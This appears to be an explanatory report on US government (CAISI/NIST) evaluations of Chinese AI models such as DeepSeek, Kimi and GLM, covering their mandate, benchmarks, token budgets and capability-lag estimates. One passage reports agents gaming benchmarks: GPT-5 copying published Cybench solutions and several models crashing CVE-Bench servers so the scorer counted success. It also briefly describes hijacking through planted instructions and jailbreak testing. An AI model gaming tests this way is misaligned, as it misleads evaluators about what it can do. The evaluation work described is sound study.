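# US government evaluations of Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek and Kimi

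## The agency, its mandate and the models it has tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. Since September 2025 it has published evaluations of models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). CAISI gives a Chinese model sets of tasks and compares its results with those of American models. The subjects vary by report. Some tests measure what a model can do in mathematics, programming or hacking, and what that work costs. Others check how easily an attacker can make the model act against its user, which harmful requests it will answer, and how often its answers repeat Chinese Communist Party positions. CAISI has also used download counts to gauge how widely people have adopted the models.

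The Commerce Secretary presented the first report as a verdict on whether American or Chinese AI is better, so it matters what kind of agency produced it and who ordered it.

### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST works with companies and other interested parties to develop voluntary standards, guidelines and risk-management frameworks for AI, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

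The office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the office had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory authority. In August 2024 it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers. Its first joint evaluation with the British government was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

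In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. NIST (2025) described the change as a reform under President Trump's direction and confirmed that the office would stay within NIST. Accounts differed on how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a description of the move as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". SSTI reported that the department had also adjusted the office's priorities so that it could act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* listed assessing international AI competition and the adoption of foreign AI systems among the renamed office's tasks.

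The name has since changed again. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the government's own usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By late November the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for instance in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, which stays the same at least until Congress acts. All the evaluations of Chinese models so far came out before the order, under the name CAISI.

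### Powers and loyalties

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the office's current mandate, which relies on cooperation. CAISI may "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and outside evaluators. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It develops test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The mandate does not let CAISI order a company to hand over a model, fine the company, or keep its product off the market, so a bad result has no legal effect on DeepSeek.

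CAISI's evaluations can influence which models other people choose. CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. NIST says that under this memorandum, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI when the government buys it. Companies choosing a model to build on can also read CAISI's reports, the first of which addresses application developers and consumers as well as officials.

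The same mandate gives CAISI an interest in the outcome. It is the American AI industry's point of contact in government, and its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and working with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore evaluates Chinese models while also being responsible for helping their American competitors. This does not prove that its evaluations are biased. Much of the work uses public tests on models that anyone can download, so other laboratories could repeat it, but outsiders have to trust CAISI's results on the private tests.

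### The instruction to test Chinese models

In July 2025, the Trump administration directed CAISI to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The order was part of America's AI Action Plan, the administration's program for AI policy. "Frontier" here means the most capable models that Chinese developers have released, whether or not they match the best American ones. NIST says CAISI was also assigned to assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and the security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" that might come with using an adversary's AI.

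The June mandate already covered part of this, but the Plan named China and added a duty to publish. That duty has shaped the work more than one might expect. CAISI has to publish figures that journalists, rival laboratories and the Chinese developers can read and dispute, whereas an intelligence agency could examine DeepSeek's models and tell only the White House.

CAISI's assignments are broad, so it had to choose things it could count. It measured capabilities by scores on sets of tasks, and adoption by downloads from model-sharing sites, among other signs. It measured security vulnerabilities by the share of staged attacks that succeed, and foreign influence by the share of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Each of these measures is incomplete. A download, for example, does not show that anyone used the model.

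### Why open weights matter to the tester

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and a fairly short program uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back. The company can monitor and filter that traffic, change the model or close a customer's account. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models this way.

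The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for anyone to download, usually on the website Hugging Face. Anyone with enough computing hardware can then run the model privately and alter it. The Chinese models that CAISI has tested are open-weight, as is gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that CAISI used for comparison in 2025.

A government can test a foreign model without asking its developer when the weights are public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure most fully. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it rented. It sent no queries to Z.ai or any other company hosting the model. Z.ai therefore had no chance to refuse the test, see the questions, or supply a better-behaved version than the public gets.

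A badly configured copy of a model performs worse than the original, and the tester's mistake can be taken for a flaw in the model. To guard against this, CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and checked that it could reproduce the scores Z.ai had reported on two sets of questions. It ran a version that stores the model's numbers at reduced precision to save memory, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users.

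The downloaded model can also differ from the product, because a company that hosts a model can add filters that the weights alone lack. CAISI warns that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also lists among its key findings that someone who runs the model on their own machines can get around whatever safeguards it has.

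CAISI can test Chinese models at full strength without their developers' help, but it needs a company's cooperation to do the same with an American model. For the GLM-5.2 report, it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Those versions are not public, so CAISI presumably got them through its agreements with the companies.

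That advantage depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights, and it begins only after a model's weights are released. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, the weights were still some days from their planned release. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

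### Benchmarks and agents

Most of CAISI's figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be compared on the same work. GPQA-Diamond, for example, which CAISI has used repeatedly, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A model's score is the percentage it gets right.

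The questions and answers in public benchmarks circulate on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Testers call this contamination. One remedy is a held-out benchmark, which the tester keeps from the public, although this also stops outsiders from checking whether the test is fair. CAISI built a held-out benchmark called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

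In a task like PortBench, the model works as an agent, meaning that it acts through tools over many steps. The model receives a goal and writes a command, and a surrounding program runs the command and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses its next command, repeating this until it finishes or uses up its allowance of text. SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark that recurs in the reports, works the same way. The agent gets the code of a real software project and a description of a fault, and has to repair it.

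A good model can score poorly as an agent if the program around it is clumsy or if it is allowed too little text. In evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI therefore gave every model the same kind of surrounding program and controlled how much text each could use (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026).

Agents have a security problem that question-answering programs mostly don't. An agent that reads its user's email will also read email from strangers, who can include instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them. Some of CAISI's tests carry out this kind of attack in a simulated office, with invented messages, calendars and documents.

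### The evaluations so far

CAISI had published six evaluations of Chinese models by early December 2026. The latest one on NIST's list of CAISI news was of GLM-5.3.

| Published | Model | Developer | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Capability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Capability, censorship, adoption |
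| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capability, lag behind US models in months, cost |
| July 17, 2026 (report dated July 8) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Capability, with a separate chapter on cyber; agent hijacking; safeguards and jailbreaks |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber only; preliminary, with UK AISI |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Assessment of the successor to GLM-5.2, published after its weights came out |

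The first report remains the broadest. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It tested how vulnerable the models were to hijacking (attacks through planted instructions) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse).

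The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking ten weeks later was much shorter. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) contains results from eight capability benchmarks, a censorship test in four languages and a comparison of downloads. It no longer covered cost or either kind of attack. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 covered cost again and added abstract reasoning to the four fields CAISI had tested before (cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics). It also expressed the gap between the two countries' best models in months. It did not cover security, censorship or adoption.

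The GLM-5.2 assessment included the attacks again and examined safeguards more closely, using a set of malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive biology questions. It has no chapter on cost, censorship or adoption. The Kimi K3 assessment was the narrowest. It covered a benchmark on writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), a simulated break-in to a company network, and a note on whether the model's safeguards interfered.

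Cyber skill is the only subject covered in all five reports from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3. Two of them include hijacking and jailbreak tests, but these were ten months apart and on different companies' models, so they offer little evidence of a trend. The reports after December 2025, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, no longer cover censorship and adoption, the subjects most directly related to the Plan's concern with foreign influence and the spread of foreign systems. The current mandate also includes backdoors, hidden behavior that a developer could plant in a model for later use. None of the five reports lists a search for backdoors among its main findings.

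## Capability as CAISI measures it

When CAISI reports that one model is more capable than another, it means the first model solved a larger share of the tasks CAISI set, under conditions CAISI chose. Those conditions include the tools the model has and the amount of text it may use. Changing either can change the score.

Developers also publish scores, often on the same benchmarks. A developer decides which results to announce, can design the software around the model to suit it, and sets how long the model may work. Even without dishonesty, two companies' scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from rather different tests. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), a study of how test design shifts the scores of reasoning models, recommends rerunning every model in a comparison under identical conditions instead of relying on official scores. CAISI does this for both the American and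 the Chinese models.

A high score also doesn't make a model the most useful one for a given job. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers can use DeepSeek V3.1 but not GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's weights. CAISI's capability scores leave out the practical advantages of openness. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on China's open-weight models, argues that for many applications these advantages can outweigh marginal gains in performance.

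### From download to score

In its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, CAISI ran its downloaded copies on rented GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) with the developers' recommended settings. These settings control how much text the model can process at once, how randomly it picks each word and how long it may reason before answering. Another setting determines whether the model's earlier reasoning remains available at its next step. Without that reasoning, an agent may have to repeat it.

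The wording of the prompt also affects scores. For the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower, so a tester who had not read Z.ai's documentation would have underrated the model.

Reproducing a developer's published scores can expose such errors. CAISI did this on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics exam, AIME 2026, for GLM-5.2. Both tests ask for a single answer and don't require the model to operate a command line over dozens of steps, so a fault in how the model's commands reach its tools could go unnoticed. Such a fault would lower the agent scores, on which Chinese models do worst.

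The 2025 evaluations followed at least part of this procedure. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendor's API. NIST refers readers of the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation to the methods section of the DeepSeek report.

For agent tasks in the 2026 reports, CAISI mostly used the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, a software package for testing AI models. ReAct is short for "reason and act", because the model writes out its reasoning before each command. The program around the model is called a scaffold, and using the same one for every model can make a model perform worse if its developer trained it to work with a different one.

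### The token budget

An agent that may try forever will solve more tasks than one that has to stop, so CAISI sets a limit. It counts text in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, and it gives some tokens more weight than others:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Output is what the model writes, including its reasoning. Unique input is the text it reads, counted once. Total input counts that text again each time the model rereads it, which happens at every step because the scaffold resends the whole record of the model's work so far.

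Take an agent that works for 24 steps, with about 16,700 tokens of new text to read at each one. It reads 400,000 different tokens. At the first step it reads 16,700 tokens, at the second 33,400, and by the last step the record has grown to 400,000. Adding up all the steps gives about 5 million tokens of total input. If the agent also writes 100,000 tokens, its use comes to:

100,000 + (0.23 × 400,000) + (0.02 × 5,000,000) = 100,000 + 92,000 + 100,000 = 292,000 weighted tokens

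Without the weights, rereading would dominate the count. The weights roughly resemble commercial pricing, where companies charge the most for output and very little for text their servers have recently processed.

In its 2026 reports, CAISI set the budget for SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software projects, at 500,000 weighted tokens. The agent in the example would finish well within this budget. If it needed 48 steps at the same rate, its output and unique input would double, but its total input would almost quadruple, to 19.6 million tokens. It would then need about 776,000 weighted tokens, so it would run out before it finished. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for PortBench and for a set of hacking challenges.

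A model that would have fixed the fault with a larger budget can therefore get the same result as one that would never have fixed it. This favors models that work concisely. A limited budget is reasonable for comparing models, since users pay for long attempts, but the scores don't measure the most a model could do with a larger one. That matters for hacking, where an attacker might pay for ten times the budget.

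### What CAISI found in 2025

In December 2025, NIST published a table comparing Kimi K2 Thinking with the three DeepSeek models and three of the American models from the September report by the percentage of tasks each solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
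| CVE-Bench | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| MMMLU | 82.7 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

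The top three rows are agent tasks. Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions, in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string called a flag. In CVE-Bench, the agent attacks a server through a known software flaw. GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and MMMLU is in several languages. SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 are sets of advanced high school mathematics problems.

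On MMLU-Pro, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 by 1.2 points. All seven models scored between 85.5 and 90.2, and a test on which every model does well can't show how far apart the best ones are. The questions are also public, so some models may have seen the answers in training. The narrow gap is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese models had caught up in scientific knowledge. Scores varied more on GPQA, where GPT-5 led V3.1 by 7.6 points.

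The agent tasks separated the models much more clearly. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench and V3.1 solved 40.0%. Such wide gaps may be partly because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a task takes 30 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 55% of its attempts, while one that does so 95% of the time finishes 21%. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how two models with similar exam results can differ greatly as agents.

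DeepSeek was also improving fastest on agent tasks. Between R1 and V3.1, its score rose from 25.4 to 54.8 on SWE-Bench Verified and from 16.7 to 40.0 on Cybench, but by only 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro.

Much of the American lead came from GPT-5. DeepSeek's V3.1 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and was only 6.9 points behind it on Cybench. If CAISI had compared DeepSeek with Anthropic alone, it would have found Anthropic ahead in hacking and software but behind in mathematics. A buyer who can choose any model can fairly compare V3.1 with the best one available, which in September 2025 was usually GPT-5.

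Hartford, a developer of open models, complains in the essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the September report left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table and lost on the two hacking tests. Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on every benchmark except Cybench. These omissions don't change the comparison with GPT-5, but the gpt-oss results support a narrower complaint. Among the open-weight models in the table, the Chinese ones were mostly ahead, which matters to buyers who need open weights, and the headline of the September release doesn't convey this.

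### "Over 20% more tasks" and "a modest improvement"

NIST's September release states that in software engineering and cyber, the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model. The figure could be a difference in percentage points or a percentage of the DeepSeek model's total.

| Benchmark | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gap in points | Proportion more tasks solved |
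|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 33.5 | 84% |
| CVE-Bench | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 11.9 | 22% |

The claim holds on all three benchmarks if it refers to a proportion, but it greatly understates the gap in hacking, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as DeepSeek. If it refers to percentage points, it holds for hacking but not for SWE-Bench Verified. NIST may have meant an average, since the three gaps average about 25 points, although the September evaluation included at least one more software benchmark, Breakpoint. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether DeepSeek was slightly or drastically behind.

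NIST described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1" across all domains, "in particular cyber and mathematical reasoning". Yet Kimi improved most on DeepSeek V3.1 in those two domains. In cyber, it gained 13.8 points on CVE-Bench and nothing on Cybench, an average of 6.9. In mathematics, it gained 6.9 points on SMT 2025 and 6.7 on OTIS-AIME. It gained only 1.4 points in software engineering and an average of about 2 on the three knowledge tests. NIST may have meant that the improvement, though modest, was concentrated in cyber and mathematics, which would fit the scores, but the sentence more naturally suggests that progress there was especially small.

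"Modest" is debatable for mathematics. V3.1 got 13.8% of the SMT problems wrong and Kimi got 6.9% wrong, so Kimi made half as many mistakes. Kimi also scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8, the only row of the table in which a Chinese model came first. But SMT 2025 has only 58 problems, so a lead of 1.3 points is less than one problem, and it is safer to say the two models performed about equally well. GPT-5 was also about three months older than Kimi. NIST's table contains no American model as recent as Kimi, so it can't show how far Kimi trailed the best American models of November 2025.

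### Developers' scores and CAISI's scores

Comparing CAISI's scores with other published figures for the same models most clearly shows the effect of its conditions. Beebom's *DeepSeek V3.1 Is Here, But It’s No Match for GPT-5* gives the SWE-Bench Verified results circulating when V3.1 came out.

| Model | Score in Beebom | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 63.0 | −11.9 |
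| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.0 | 54.8 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 0 |

Zvi Mowshowitz had already wondered about DeepSeek's figure, writing in *DeepSeek v3.1 Is Not Having a Moment* that "a true 66" would be very strong. CAISI's lower score of 54.8 does not prove that DeepSeek inflated its result, because GPT-5's score fell slightly more in the same test. GPT-5's lead over V3.1 on this benchmark was nearly unchanged, at 8.9 points in the published figures and 8.2 in CAISI's.

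In its 2026 reports, CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely causes are differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a task), the scaffold and the token budget. All three are plausible, because a developer can tune its instructions and scaffold to suit its own model and give it a larger token budget. The identical scores for R1-0528 show that the effect varies, so readers can't convert a developer's score into a CAISI score by subtracting eleven points. Comparing CAISI's 54.8 for DeepSeek with OpenAI's own 74.9 for GPT-5 would more than double the gap.

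The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the conditions. NIST says that CAISI committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, which guards against choosing tests that the Chinese model happens to fail. This doesn't show whether the benchmarks represent what people use models for. Three of the eight benchmarks in the 2025 table involve agents, and two of those are about hacking, so an average over the table would reflect CAISI's priorities as a national-security tester.

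### How much weight the scores can bear

Several of the benchmarks are small. Cybench has 40 tasks and CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench has 15, according to CAISI's write-up of its agent tests. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems. If the December evaluation used the same version of CVE-Bench, Kimi's 13.8-point lead over V3.1 amounts to about two tasks.

Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. If the 15 tasks are a random sample of all similar tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of up to 13 points. On Cybench the standard error is at most about 8 points for each model, so the 33.5-point gap between GPT-5 and V3.1 is very unlikely to be due to chance. NIST's table for Kimi K2 Thinking has no margins of error, but CAISI's 2026 report on GLM-5.2 includes them.

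A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Many of the scores in the table don't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so CAISI must have averaged over repeated attempts, at least on those benchmarks. *Evaluation is All You Need* estimated that, for four small models derived from DeepSeek R1, measuring a score on the 30-problem AIME 2024 to within one point would take between 73 and 116 runs. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't make the 30 problems more representative of mathematics as a whole.

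Some agents also scored points by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, described a search through the logs of its past agent tests. An AI tool flagged suspicious attempts, and people checked the ones that had succeeded. In three Cybench attempts, GPT-5 solved the challenge by finding a published solution online. On CVE-Bench, several models crashed the target server by flooding it with data when they were supposed to exploit a particular flaw. The scoring program counted the task as solved because the server was down.

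Such cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the logs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on CVE-Bench, and possibly more, since the tool can miss cases. The successful cheats that CAISI lists all involve American models, so cheating probably widened the measured gap a little, but it can't explain most of the gap. Even if GPT-5 had attempted each Cybench challenge only once, three answers obtained by cheating would account for 7.5 of its 73.5 points, and V3.1 would still be 26 points behind without them. On CVE-Bench, the write-up lists Opus 4 among the models that cheated but not GPT-5, which scored almost the same.

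Hartford raises a different objection, that outsiders can't reproduce results from CAISI's "secret benchmarks". In the 2025 table this applies mainly to CVE-Bench, because CAISI's version contains private tasks. Cybench, SWE-Bench Verified, and the knowledge and mathematics tests are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run V3.1 on them. Hartford also summarizes the findings as "slightly worse on certain benchmarks". That is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for Cybench, where V3.1 solved little more than half as many tasks as GPT-5.

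According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the September report's researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they tested. Those domains leave out much of what people use chatbots for, such as writing, translation and advice. The 2025 scores are good evidence that GPT-5 was well ahead of DeepSeek's models at hacking challenges and moderately ahead at repairing software, but much weaker evidence of which model would be better at writing a letter.

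## Capability lag in months

In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI expressed the model's gap with American models in months, because benchmark scores don't show how long ago American models reached the same level. A Chinese model's capability lag is the time between the release of an American model of about the same estimated ability and the release of the Chinese model. CAISI put V4's lag at about eight months because it judged the model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

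To match models in this way, CAISI needs a single ability score for each model, even though models from different years were often tested on different benchmarks. It calculates this score using Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method from exam research.

### A common scale of ability

A student who gets 60% on one exam may be more capable than a student who gets 80% on another, if the first exam was harder. If other students have answered questions from both exams, a statistician can use their answers to estimate the difficulty of every question and the ability of every student at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Its V4 evaluation used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, according to NIST.

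CAISI chose the simplest version of the method, the one-parameter logistic model. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability θ equals the task's difficulty δ. Its chance of success approaches 1 on much easier tasks and 0 on much harder ones. CAISI knows only how each model did on each task, so it looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit those results.

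The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in Elo points, named after the chess rating system. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point lead multiplies them by slightly more than three.

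V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the V4 report's score table, has 1260. A 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. The gap in percentage points is very different on easier and harder tasks.

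| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

A factor of 14 looks smaller in a benchmark's overall score because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 had a 10% chance of solving each task in half the benchmark and a 90% chance on each of the rest, it would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 80%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

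### From ability to a date

CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. If every task had counted equally, SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 software repair problems, would have counted about sixteen times as much as OTIS-AIME, a mathematics exam with 30. Under CAISI's weighting, a benchmark has more influence when its domain contains few others. Of the nine benchmarks in the V4 report, three are in mathematics and only one is in abstract reasoning.

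CAISI then plots each model's estimated ability against its release date. It counts a model as frontier if its estimated ability was higher than that of any earlier model from the same country, and it fits a least-squares line through each country's frontier models. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the typical lag. NIST puts it at roughly eight months, which agrees with the result of matching V4 to GPT-5.

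CAISI's estimate of V4's ability has a small statistical margin of error, with a 95% interval of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also stands near 800 points, American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month. An error of 28 points would then shift V4's estimated lag by about two weeks, much less than the choice of tests can shift it.

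### Eight months or two

DeepSeek published its own benchmark results for V4. By those results, V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out only about two months earlier. CAISI placed V4 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means that Opus has about three times V4's odds on a given task. NIST published these scores for the two models:

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead in points |
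|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | −16 |
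| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | −17 |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so CAISI's tests support DeepSeek's claim on those six. The disagreement comes from the last three, on which V4 averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. CAISI's weighting rule would give these three half the total weight if the fit used only the report's nine benchmarks, but the fit also includes older ones, so the true share may differ.

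Equal scores on the first six benchmarks are weak evidence of equal ability, because those tests hardly separate any of the models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, averages 85% on them and GPT-5.5 averages 92%, although CAISI's scale puts the two 511 points apart. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 solves 71% and GPT-5.4 mini solves 32%. The three hard benchmarks leave more room for differences between models, which is a good reason to rely on them, but the eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on three tests.

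### The dispute over held-out tests

Outsiders can't check two of the three benchmarks. PortBench is private to CAISI. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used an unpublished part of it. Hartford's complaint about "secret benchmarks" is stronger here than it was in 2025, because DeepSeek can't examine the PortBench tasks its model did badly on, run them with a different scaffold, or look for faults in the scoring.

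CAISI's main defense of its private tests is that they largely avoid the risk of contamination. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it can't have picked PortBench because V4 failed it. CAISI didn't write the ARC puzzles, but they are only "semi-private", so a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI also averages the results differently from the foundation, so its 46% isn't comparable with the foundation's official scores.

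CAISI built CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it describes as public, from 285 difficult challenges on a hacking-practice platform developed by Arizona State University. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on this benchmark, nearly as much as on the private tests, so the gap isn't due to secrecy alone. But the V4 score is an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of the challenges and used the IRT model to fill in the rest.

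The scores don't show that V4 memorized public answers. V4 scores 30 points lower on PortBench, a private software test, than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. American models also score lower on PortBench, with drops of 32 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, 19 for Opus 4.6 and 3 for GPT-5.5. If a drop as large as V4's proved memorization, it would prove it for GPT-5.4 mini too. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and weaker models lose more on harder tests. Chance is an unlikely explanation for V4's low PortBench score, since the score's standard error is 5.4 points and Opus 4.6 leads by 16.

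The 16-point gap is therefore probably real, and outsiders could learn more about its cause if CAISI published some retired PortBench tasks. In May, CAISI said it planned to release a detailed description of the benchmark.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of no more than two months in coding. CAISI again disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

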